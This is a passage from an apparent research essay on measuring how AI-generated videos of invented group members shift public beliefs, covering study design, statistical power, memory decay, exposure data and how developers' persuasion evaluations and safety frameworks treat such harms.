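Here c is +½ if the clip mentions food stamps and −½ if it does not. The overall average answer is β₀, and β₁ is the average effect of the group cue, which is what the researchers want to know. Some clips lead to higher answers in both versions, and tⱼ captures this. The cue also matters more in some clips than in others, and uⱼ is how far its effect in clip j differs from the average. Everything else about the person and the moment goes into eᵢⱼ. With n people in each group and q clips, the standard error of the average effect is

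√(2σₑ² ÷ n + σᵤ² ÷ q)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the e values and σᵤ that of the u values. Adding people shrinks only the first term. The table gives the standard error in percentage points if σₑ is 20 points and the cue's effect has a standard deviation of two points from clip to clip.

| Clips in the pool | 1,570 people per group | 6,280 people per group | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
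| 4 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Detecting a two-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.71 or less. A study with four clips can't reach this, however many people take part. Its test is also stricter, because estimating the variation between clips from only four of them raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 3.2. A study with fifty clips comes close to the required standard error with 1,570 people per group and reaches it easily with more people.

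An ordinary comparison of group averages leaves out the second term, so its standard error would be 0.71 however few clips were used. Suppose the cue's average effect across all possible clips is zero, but its effect varies by two points between clips. With four clips and 1,570 people per group, the ordinary test would give a significant result about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 6,280 people per group, this would rise to about 51%, because the larger sample measures the effects of those four particular clips more precisely.

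Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, calculate the power of many such designs. In one example, each participant responds to eight targets, such as faces, half in each condition, and differences between targets account for 30% of the variation in responses. By their formula, even with unlimited participants, a medium effect (d = 0.5) would produce an average test statistic of only 1.3, well below the roughly 2.4 needed for significance. Studies often use few targets. A meta-analysis of research on judging deception found an average of 80 participants per study but only 12 targets.

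Two of Judd and colleagues' recommendations apply directly to synthetic exemplars. The first is to use the same clips in both conditions wherever possible, because tⱼ then cancels out. This works for comparing synthetic clips with and without the group cue, but comparing synthetic clips with clips of real recipients involves different clips and so needs a larger pool. The second is to give each participant different targets. They warn that finding enough targets can be impractical, since 30 participants with 15 targets each would need 450. A video generator makes it much easier to produce that many, but somebody still has to check every clip, so a pool of 50 to 100 is more realistic.

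Participants in a mock feed see several clips before they answer once, so the model can use the averages of tⱼ and uⱼ over the clips each person saw. The pool of clips has to be much larger than the number in one feed, or everybody will see nearly the same set.

### From one clip to sixty

An experiment that compares no clips with twenty clips can't show whether the twentieth clip made any difference. The table gives the rise in the average estimate, in percentage points, for two invented audiences whose results would be almost identical in such an experiment.

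| Clips seen | The first few do most of the work | Each clip adds nearly as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 9.7 | 22.6 |

Both columns come from the same formula:

rise = M × N ÷ (N + h)

N is the number of clips, M is the largest rise that any number of clips could produce, and h is the number of clips that produces half that rise. In the first column, M is 10 and h is 2. The second column describes the viewer from the exemplar model's worked example, who already remembers 200 recipients, so M is 98 and h is 200. Researchers who randomly assign people to 0, 1, 5, 20 or 60 clips can fit this curve and estimate h, which is small if the effect saturates and large if it accumulates. If h is far above 60, the curve is nearly straight over the range tested, and the data can't show where it would level off. It is then more honest to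 report the average rise per clip than an estimate of M.

The formula assumes that more clips never lower the estimate, but a learner who doubts the source could start to discount the clips after seeing many of them. So researchers should look at the group averages before they fit any curve, especially the difference between 60 clips and 20. That difference is 0.6 points for the first audience and 13.7 for the second. Detecting a two-point difference between these groups would again take about 1,570 people in each, or about 7,850 across all five groups. If the difference is not significant, researchers can conclude that the effect has saturated only if the confidence interval also rules out more than a small gain from the extra 40 clips.

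Every group should spend the same time watching. Sixty clips of 15 seconds, the length of the Atlanta video, take 15 minutes, and neutral clips can fill the remaining places for people who see fewer synthetic exemplars. But the number of exemplars then rises with their share of the feed, since someone who gets 60 sees nothing else and someone who gets five sees them among 55 neutral clips. A sixth group that sees 20 exemplars in a feed of only 20 clips would help to separate the effects of number and share. If its answers match those of people who saw 20 exemplars among 60 clips, the share of the feed probably matters little.

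### What is left after a day

The farm study still found differences between its groups of readers after a week or two, but it did not track how quickly the effect of a case fades. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) did, using a question much like one about a base rate. Participants learned of three hypothetical products, each with positive and negative reviews. Every share of positive reviews was equally likely at the start, so the best first guess was 50%. For one product, participants read a story that gave one randomly chosen review's rating and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. For another, they saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For the third, they got no further information. They then estimated the chance that a random review was positive, with money at stake, and answered again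 a day later.

Statistics at first moved beliefs by 20.6 points from the starting value of 50%, slightly more than the 18.3 points for stories. A day later, the effect had fallen to 5.6 points for statistics and 12.3 for stories. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports losses of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. Participants correctly remembered the type and direction of the information for 61% of stories and 27% of statistics.

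This is good evidence from a preregistered experiment with a final sample of 985 people. Graeber and colleagues excluded people whose first answer moved in the wrong direction after a statistic, which favours the stories because it raises the statistics' starting figure and makes their decline look steeper. But they excluded at most 50 people for any reason after the follow-up, too few to explain a fall of 15 points.

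The result matters for the group in the mock-feed study that sees only the official figure. Suppose a set of clips raises a viewer's estimate by six points and an accurate statistic lowers it by six, returning it to where it started. If the effects add together and fade at the published rates, a day later the clips will still contribute 4.1 points and the statistic only −1.6, leaving her estimate 2.5 points above its starting value. Researchers who measured only the immediate effect would conclude that the statistic had cancelled out the clips.

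In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found in incentivised online experiments that false stories had a substantial effect on beliefs, while false numbers had little or none. Researchers should therefore also follow up the people who saw labelled clips, since the source discount may have changed a week later.

Longer follow-ups exist, but they compare stories with other messages rather than measure how long a story's effect lasts. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, mostly about health, that compared a single story with a message that gave reasons or evidence without a story. The stories were more persuasive by a d of 0.14 straight afterwards and 0.16 at follow-up, one to 180 days later. That difference could persist even if both effects faded. For example, if the story had an effect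 of 0.40 and the other message 0.26, and a month later the figures were 0.20 and 0.06, the difference would still be 0.14 although half of the story's effect had gone.

The lead itself may also shrink over time. Across studies, it was 0.002 smaller for each extra day of follow-up. Oschatz and Marker describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it comes to 0.12, which is most of the average lead. The estimate compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain this.

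### Twenty clips at once or one a day

On TikTok, people are more likely to see such clips over weeks than in one sitting. To see how much this could matter, suppose each clip adds one point and loses 32% of its effect on the first day, as stories did in the review experiment. Someone who sees twenty clips in one sitting and answers at once will have gained 20 points. Someone who sees one clip a day and answers just after the twentieth will have gained 3.1 points if each clip goes on losing 32% of its remaining effect every day, or 13.9 if the loss stops after the first day. A single session could therefore exaggerate the effect of a month of ordinary scrolling slightly or greatly, and researchers can't tell which from a one-day follow-up.

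Spacing the clips out affects more than forgetting. Viewers are likely to become suspicious if they see twenty similar women in a row, but may not if they see one a day. Each daily clip could also remind them of earlier ones, or they could meet real recipients in between. Graeber and colleagues found that stories lost more of their influence when they resembled one another, apparently because people mixed them up. This may be less of a problem for the food stamp clips, because participants in the Graeber study had to remember which story belonged to which product, whereas a viewer who confuses two women selling benefits still remembers women selling benefits.

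A fair comparison would have everyone open the feed daily for 20 days, so that participation would be equally tiring for all. One group would see one clip a day, and another would see neutral posts until day 20 and then all 20 clips. Both groups would answer at the end of day 20, so the last clip would be equally recent for each. A third group would see only neutral posts and provide the baseline.

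### Follow-up dates and dropout

Good times to ask again are one day, one week and one month after the clips. The first allows a comparison with the review experiment, and the later two show whether the decline continues. This schedule delays the debriefing, so it suits only invented groups and favourable traits. Each participant should answer at only one of these times, chosen at random, because a person who answers every time may repeat an earlier figure. The day after the review experiment, only 1.5% of people mentioned their earlier answer, but a remembered answer can still influence a new one.

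The sample has to be large enough to detect the effect after it has faded. Detecting an immediate effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group. If half of the effect remains after a month, detecting it then takes 1,570 per group. If only 69% of participants complete the follow-up, as in the review experiment, the researchers have to start with almost 2,300 per group.

Dropout after the clips is a more serious problem than dropout before them, because the clips themselves may cause certain people to leave. Suppose 80% of the neutral group answer at follow-up but only 70% of those who saw the clips. The researchers can allow for this by assuming that anyone who stayed after seeing the clips would also have stayed without them. They then compare the groups twice, once without the highest eighth of the neutral group's answers and once without the lowest eighth. The true effect on people who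 would have stayed either way should lie between the two results. With a standard deviation of 20 points, though, removing either eighth shifts the neutral group's average by about 4.7 points, so the range would be too wide to show whether there was a two-point effect.

It is better to prevent dropout, which researchers can do by inviting only people who have already completed an earlier survey, paying most of the reward at the last survey, and keeping the follow-up to two or three minutes. They should report the dropout rate in each group and check whether the people who stayed had similar baseline answers across groups. If the rates are equal and the baseline answers match, losing 30% of participants mainly reduces precision, though the results will describe the kind of people who stay.

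### Planning for a null result

Eight groups create the same problem as eight outcomes. They allow 28 pairwise comparisons, of which about 1.4 would be significant by chance. Preregistration guards against picking out those results afterwards. Before collecting data, the researchers file a dated plan that names the main question and comparison, the statistical model, the sizes of the sample and the clip pool, and the rules for excluding people. They can still depart from the plan if they report the change. Jordan and colleagues, for example, replaced their registered method for analysing the distance between questions with a simpler one and explained why.

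The plan should also state the smallest effect worth detecting. That choice depends on the effect's consequences, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough people. Two points is reasonable for a first study, since a smaller shift would be expensive to detect and easy to confuse with small differences between the groups. For a platform with millions of viewers, one point could matter, and the sample should be four times as large.

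The clips may have had an effect even if the result is not significant. Suppose a study with 1,570 people per group and a pool of fifty clips finds an average rise of 0.3 points, with the standard error of 0.77 from the table. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 1.8, so the researchers can report that the clips probably raised the average estimate by less than 1.8 points. This rules out the two-point effect they were looking for but not a one-point effect. A study of this size has about a 74% chance of detecting a true two-point rise, and the same chance of ruling out a two-point rise if the true effect is zero.

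Oschatz and Marker's results for beliefs show why the upper end of an interval is more useful than a finding of no difference. At follow-up, stories had a larger effect than the other kind of message by 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.34, and Oschatz and Marker concluded that the two kinds did not differ in their effect on beliefs. On a question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the upper end of that interval would be a difference of almost seven points.

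The bound applies only to the dose, delay and question used in the study. It also depends on design choices, such as whether the researchers asked the question beforehand. If they did, and this shrank the effect by 20%, an upper limit of 1.8 points in the data corresponds to 2.25 points among people who never saw the question in advance, so the study has not ruled out a two-point effect among them.

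## Estimating the effect on a whole population

An experiment can show how much a given number of clips shifts the beliefs of the people who watch them. To estimate the effect on a whole country, researchers need three quantities: how many synthetic exemplars circulate, how many each person sees, and how much each dose shifts belief. The change in the average adult's estimate is then

average shift = sum over every N of (share of adults who see N clips × shift that N clips cause × fraction of the shift that remains)

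Experiments can estimate the last two factors, but the share of adults who see N clips has to be measured in real feeds, and it is by far the least known of the three.

The total number of AI videos generated is a poor guide to their effect on a population's beliefs about social groups. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. The estimate is a sum of figures that companies publish, and well over half of the lower total comes from one product, Grok Imagine. But a video that its maker never posts has no audience, and most AI videos presumably have nothing to do with welfare recipients or immigrants.

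### Counts of AI content about real groups

Watchdogs and journalists have counted AI posts about particular groups. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) mainly covers migrants in Britain, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) covers Muslims, and CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* covers Jews. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) studies TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI content, regardless of subject.

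| Source | What they counted | How they found it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Racist AI videos on TikTok, many of them about migrants in small boats | Reporters searched for them and describe no sampling method | Almost 8.5 million views |
| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | 1,326 anti-Muslim posts on X, Instagram and Facebook, May 2023 to May 2025 | Researchers picked 297 accounts with a record of hateful posts | 24.5 million views, nearly all on X |
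| CyberWell | 307 antisemitic posts on several platforms, January 2025 to February 2026 | The organisation compiled and vetted its own collection | Over 30 million views |
| Stanusch and colleagues | 43,798 posts by 354 TikTok accounts | Researchers trained a TikTok feed to show AI videos and followed the accounts that appeared | Over 4.5 billion views |

None of these samples is random, so nobody can extrapolate from them to a whole platform. They show that at least this much content existed.

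The largest figure, the 4.5 billion views in Stanusch and colleagues' collection, has the least to do with beliefs about groups. The most-viewed accounts posted things like animals and toddlers, and only 8 of the 383 accounts first identified specialised in an antisemitic trend. The views also seem to have built up over the accounts' whole history, since only 9,898 of the posts date from the month of monitoring. Still, some of the posts were synthetic exemplars of social groups. In fake interviews, invented immigrants repeated stereotypes about themselves, such as living off welfare. One account that posted anti-immigrant material and false news had gathered 85 million views on 1,333 videos.

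There seems to be no comparable count for Black Americans. The evidence consists of individual clips, such as the SNAP videos and one, described by Axios, in which Black women scream and pound on a door under the caption "store under attack".

Counts of hateful posts also include many that are not exemplars. Several of the British videos show soldiers firing at migrants' boats. These videos may well make viewers more hostile, but they don't show a migrant doing anything from which a viewer could generalise. About a third of the 307 posts in CyberWell's collection do link a trait to a group, because they depict Jews as greedy or obsessed with money.

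Even when a clip shows a member of a group, you can't tell from a count which way the clip moves beliefs. URL Media's *Is It Real?* (2026) describes a page that has posted thousands of AI videos of people confronting US immigration agents. In one clip, with nearly 6 million views, a Mexican woman strikes an agent. Some viewers will take this as evidence that immigrants are violent, and others that they are brave.

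Researchers also have to separate invented cases from real ones that somebody selected. *Manufacturing the Great Replacement* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) documents a covert advertising campaign, much of it anti-Muslim and anti-migrant, with 533 million recorded "exposures" in 30 countries. The campaign used some AI-generated material, including parody songs, but the total covers all its advertising. *News Influencers Cash in on The "Criminal Immigrant" Narrative* (Vo and Rabiyah, 2026) describes a Spanish-language news influencer who posted 207 videos about alleged crimes in 2025. One video, built around surveillance footage of a man on the New York subway, has more than 19 million views. The same audience also follows accounts whose videos are "increasingly AI-generated". A useful count would therefore record whether AI invented the person in each post and whether the post shows that person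 as an example of a group with some trait.

### The best exposure data so far

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closest to measuring what people see. In October 2025, its team collected about 3.3 million posts on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, using keywords on migration, health, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine. The team then randomly drew 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views, so that a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged each post.

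On TikTok, 25% of the relevant posts contained misinformation, and 24% of those included AI-generated images or video. On YouTube the figures were 12% and 19%. Migration accounted for about 10% of the misinformation on TikTok, so about 2.5% of what people saw there on the five topics was misinformation about migration. If AI-generated images and video were as common in those posts as in other misinformation, about 0.6% of what people saw on the five topics was AI-generated misinformation about migration.

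The true share of synthetic exemplars could be higher, because the fact-checkers looked for AI only in posts they had already classified as misinformation. If a clip showed an invented woman confessing to something but made no claim about other people, they might have classified it as "borderline" or "abusive" instead. Adding those two categories raises the share of problematic posts on TikTok to 43%.

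Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. An experimenter who wants to predict the effect of real feeds should therefore give most weight to the results for unlabelled clips.

### From views to people

One person can account for many views. If each of the 8.5 million views in the British investigation came from a different adult in the United Kingdom, about 15% of the country's roughly 55 million adults saw one of the videos. If viewers averaged five views each, the share falls to 3%, and it falls further if some of them were children or lived abroad.

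Some published totals are even harder to interpret. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate reports 27.3 million "engagements", the sum of views, likes, comments and shares, so someone who watches a post, likes it and shares it counts three times. The 533 million exposures in the advertising campaign combine views, reach and impressions. Impressions count every time an advertisement appears, whereas reach is meant to count each account once per advertisement. The total could mean that over 500 million people saw one advertisement each, or that about 5 million people saw a hundred each.

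How much this matters depends on the dose curve. Suppose 100 adults have 60 views in total. The way those views are spread among them affects the two hypothetical audiences from the discussion of dose very differently.

| How the 60 views are spread | Average shift if the first few clips do most of the work | Average shift if each clip adds nearly as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people see one clip each | 2.0 points | 0.29 points |
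| One person sees all 60 | 0.10 points | 0.23 points |

A view count alone isn't enough to estimate the effect on a population, because the effect can also depend on how the views are distributed. If the effect on each person levels off after a few views, the same number of views can have twenty times as much influence when spread across many people as when concentrated among a few. If the effect accumulates with each view, the distribution hardly changes the average.

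Researchers can learn the distribution from viewing histories that people donate. TikTok lets users download a list of the videos they have watched, with times and durations. In *SILC* (2026), an engineering study of short-video delivery, 100 users each provided about six months of this history for $15. They watched an average of 332 videos a day.

Combining the two sources gives a rough dose. If 5% of those videos concerned the five European topics, which is a guess, the average user would see about 500 of them a month. At 0.6%, three would be AI-generated misinformation about migration. If all the misinformation about migration were AI-generated, there would be about twelve. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because the donors and the fact-checked posts come from different years and perhaps different countries. They are also averages, and most users might see none while a few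 see dozens.

A hundred donors are too few to estimate precisely how many people have seen such clips. If 10 of them had, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. With 2,000 donors and the same 10% share, the margin would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. Researchers also have to retrieve the videos quickly. The *SILC* team could get information on only 2.65 million of the 3.9 million videos in its histories, partly because some had disappeared. Hateful clips may disappear faster than most, since 63.5% of the posts in CyberWell's collection were no longer online.

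### A worked estimate

Suppose that 10% of adults see enough synthetic exemplars to raise their estimate of some trait by two percentage points, and that half of the rise remains after a month. The average for all adults then rises by

0.10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points

An ordinary opinion poll would almost certainly miss a shift of 0.1 points. With 2,000 respondents and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20 ÷ √2,000, or about 0.45 points. Measuring a change takes two polls, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.63 points. The pollsters would have a 5.3% chance of finding a significant change, compared with 5% if opinion had not changed. To have an 80% chance, they would need about 630,000 people in each poll.

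The 0.1-point estimate is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.56 points if the share of adults exposed is between 2% and 20%, the initial shift is between one and four points, and the fraction remaining is between 30% and 70%. Repeated waves could have a larger effect. If a similar wave reached a tenth of adults every month, and the effects added up while halving monthly, the average would settle at about 0.2 points above its starting value at the end of each month, and would be higher just after a wave.

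### Changing what people see in their own feeds

A poll estimates the effect poorly because 90% of its respondents saw none of the exemplars. Researchers can avoid this dilution by controlling what each participant sees. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the platform's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension then reordered the posts.

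After a three-day baseline, the intervention ran for a week in the summer of 2024. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with unchanged feeds (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a second experiment, the extension inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, and warmth fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few could have been answering just to please the researchers.

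Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects may be much smaller. Even if the true effect of removing hostile posts is 2.11 degrees, an experiment of that size would detect it only a little more than half the time. Detecting an effect of one degree with 80% power would take about 5,700 people. The experiments also measured people's feelings towards a group, not their estimates of how common anything is. Still, they show that a modest change in a real feed can shift people's answers within a week.

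For synthetic exemplars, removing clips is better than adding them. A browser extension that hides clips people would otherwise have seen exposes nobody to demeaning material, and it measures the effect of the amount people actually see. But it only works on people who see such clips, so researchers have to find those people first. Piccardi and colleagues also had to ask participants to use X only through a web browser, and this kind of extension can't hide clips in the phone apps where people watch much of their short video.

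### Surveys around a burst of clips

When many clips appear within a few weeks, as in October 2025, a panel survey can help by asking the same people the same question before and after. Suppose 2,000 people answered in September and November, and their viewing histories show that 200 saw the clips in between. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the difference in average change between viewers and non-viewers has a standard error of 1.15 points. Researchers would detect a two-point shift about 41% of the time, or 80% of the time with 5,200 panel members. That sample size is realistic, unlike two polls of 630,000.

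People were not randomly assigned to be viewers or non-viewers, though, so other content in the viewers' feeds could have changed their estimates. Checking whether the two groups' estimates had moved in parallel over several earlier surveys would help, but a burst of news can still affect the groups differently for the first time.

Takedowns allow a cleaner comparison. The account with 85 million views that Stanusch and colleagues tracked became inaccessible on 17 October 2025, probably because TikTok deleted it. Researchers could use donated histories to compare the account's regular viewers with viewers of similar accounts that stayed up. If the first group's estimates fell relative to the second's, the clips had probably been keeping them higher.

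### Natural experiments on crime news

Economists have used outside changes of this kind to study real news. *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) examines Italy's switch from analogue to digital television, which reached different regions at different times. The switch gave viewers many more channels, and the channels that reported most on crime lost much of their audience. Concern about crime fell where this happened, mainly among older people, who watch more television and use fewer other sources. Because the timetable did not depend on viewers' beliefs, the fall is hard to explain by less worried people choosing different channels.

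In *The Usual Suspects* (2024), Sekou Keita, Thomas Renault and Jérôme Valette studied a change in the mix of offenders whose origin was reported. In 2016 the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a newspaper in eastern Germany, began to state the origin of every offender in its crime reports, including Germans. They combined more than half a million crime articles from German newspapers with a national panel survey covering 2014 to 2018. Stating every offender's origin made people less concerned about immigration, especially when it revealed that offenders were German.

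To see why that could happen, suppose a newspaper covers 100 offenders, 80 German and 20 foreign, but mentions origin for only 5 of the Germans and 15 of the foreigners. Readers then see 20 offenders with a stated origin, of whom 75% are foreign. Once the newspaper states every offender's origin, the foreign share drops to 20%, although the crimes are the same.

These studies are the best evidence that the choice of cases can shift opinion outside a laboratory by enough for a survey to detect. However, both are about news that people had good reason to believe, from sources they used regularly for years, and both measured concern rather than estimates of how many people commit crimes. They therefore cannot be used to estimate the shift per clip in the population formula.

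Cultivation research, which covers even longer exposure, holds that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as it appears on television, for instance as more violent than it is. Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled five decades of this work in *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021) and found an average correlation of about .11 between viewing and such beliefs. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, someone whose viewing is one standard deviation above average would give an estimate about two points higher than an average viewer.

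Most of that evidence is correlational, so the two points may not be an effect of television. Frightened people may stay at home and watch more, and age, income and neighbourhood influence both viewing and fear. A single factor that correlated at .33 with each would produce a correlation of .11 even if television had no influence. The figure could also be too low, because if nearly everyone has absorbed the same messages for decades, comparing heavy viewers with light ones misses any effect the two groups share.

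### Does it matter in aggregate?

Many researchers doubt that cheaper fabrication changes much. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that misinformation was already plentiful before generative AI and that demand for it, rather than supply, limits how much people consume. Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe strongly motivated to seek it out.

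If exposure to synthetic exemplars is concentrated, the people who see most of the clips may already be convinced, so their beliefs may change little. If three-quarters of viewers are already convinced and shift by half a point, while the rest shift by two points, the average shift among viewers is 0.875 points. The population effect in the worked estimate then falls from 0.1 to 0.044 points.

The effect due to AI is smaller still because real cases are plentiful. SNAP has about 22 million recipient households, so if investigators prove fraud in 14 of every 10,000, there are about 31,000 real cases. A person watching 332 videos a day would need three months to see one clip about each, so anyone who wants to show only cheats can do so without inventing any. If four out of five synthetic clips replace a real, equally selective clip with the same influence, only a fifth of the effect is due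 to AI, and the estimate falls from 0.044 to about 0.009 points. The Piccardi team also cites large experiments during the 2020 election that changed how Facebook and Instagram feeds worked and found no evidence of an effect on polarisation.

These arguments are strong, but each depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI video. Much of the evidence on concentration comes from visits to unreliable websites and from platforms where people mostly see accounts they chose to follow, whereas TikTok and Instagram now recommend many posts from accounts that users don't follow. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Dupré, 2026) describes tests by the Nexus Project, a research group on antisemitism. On a new account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. Meta disputed the group's report,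 so the reporter ran her own test. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (Dupré, 2026) reports that searches for neutral terms such as "rabbi" were enough to start filling her feed with antisemitic posts within 20 minutes.

People can therefore end up with such a feed without seeking it out. But she did open some of the hateful posts and look through the accounts behind them, and a handful of test accounts can't show how many ordinary users have the same experience. Science Feedback's figures don't show this either. A quarter of views on sensitive topics is a large share, but a small group of heavy users could account for most of those views.

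People who are already convinced may also change their beliefs more than sceptics assume. Gregor Daschmann's exemplar experiments, in which prior attitudes made little difference, are consistent with this. Someone who dislikes SNAP and thinks that 10% of recipients sell their benefits can come to think that 30% do. If she was already at the hostile end of the scale, attitude questions would miss this change, but asking her to estimate the percentage would detect it.

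Probably few of those 31,000 households would boast on camera, and real examples of the most inflammatory scenes may hardly exist. It is unclear whether AI clips replace selective footage or add to it. The answer probably differs by topic, since surveillance video is abundant for crime but not for selling food stamps. Budak and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is harmless, either. They want platforms to be held accountable for what happens among the heaviest consumers, for whom an average is least informative.

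Knowing how many synthetic exemplars each person sees, along with what that person believed beforehand, would help settle the dispute. Platforms could calculate this from their own logs, but they have been reluctant to share much simpler data. When Science Feedback asked six of them for a random sample of public posts, only LinkedIn provided one. A representative panel of a few thousand people who donate their histories and answer a question about their beliefs would be nearly as useful.

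The other is a replacement experiment among people who regularly see synthetic exemplars. An extension could leave the feed unchanged for one group, replace each invented case with a neutral post for a second, and replace it with a real but equally selective case for a third. If estimates fall only with neutral posts, real cases have the same effect as invented ones, and the sceptics are right that AI adds little. If estimates fall as much with real cases, the invented ones have an effect that real ones don't. If participants also gave their estimates beforehand, detecting a two-point difference would take about 800 people per group. If only one adult in ten qualifies, the researchers would have to screen about 24,000.

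## Adding the measurement to AI evaluations

AI developers and public research institutes already test whether models can change people's minds, usually in a conversation where the model argues for a position. Other researchers count stereotypes in the output of image and video generators. A test of synthetic exemplars would have to combine these approaches by showing people a generator's output and measuring how it changes their beliefs about a group.

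### What persuasion tests measure now

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted agreement by 11.76 percentage points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

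Supplying facts made the biggest difference to persuasion. Models told to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A clip of a woman saying she sells her food stamps contains hardly any general claims to count, so a model's score on this test is a poor guide to how persuasive its invented people would be.

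Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100, and either chatted with a model that had a hidden goal or read one-sided information cards. They then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

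In some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others, they gave it the same goal without that instruction. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a tactic with the instruction and 8.8% without it, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions. The researchers therefore recommend measuring a model's behaviour and its effect separately. Likewise, a count of the stereotyped clips a generator produces may not predict how far those clips shift beliefs. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

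### Manipulation in company frameworks and the EU code

The largest developers publish frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts through interactions with people, and severe harm is likely to result.

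OpenAI's 2023 draft Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

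In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI sets no capability levels for manipulation in it, and argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

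Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it wrote for California's law and other regulations. The framework is separate from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is among the risks it covers. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the code and the Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

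The SNAP clips fit badly into these definitions. Google's threshold concerns people who interact with a model, but someone watching a clip on TikTok doesn't. OpenAI's category includes coordinated campaigns, but many separate accounts may post such clips just to earn money. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and a diffuse effect has no single incident. Monitoring posts doesn't reveal what viewers believe, though OpenAI has a good reason to favour it, since the harm depends on who posts the clips and how many people watch them.

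### Why a test of one message can miss the shift

Suppose twenty clips raise viewers' average estimate of some trait by three points, with each clip adding 0.15 points. With 1,570 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, a test of one clip would have about a 5.5% chance of finding a significant effect, barely more than the 5% expected if the clip did nothing. To have an 80% chance, researchers would need about 280,000 people per group. They could test all twenty clips separately, find no significant effect in any of them, and so miss the three-point shift.

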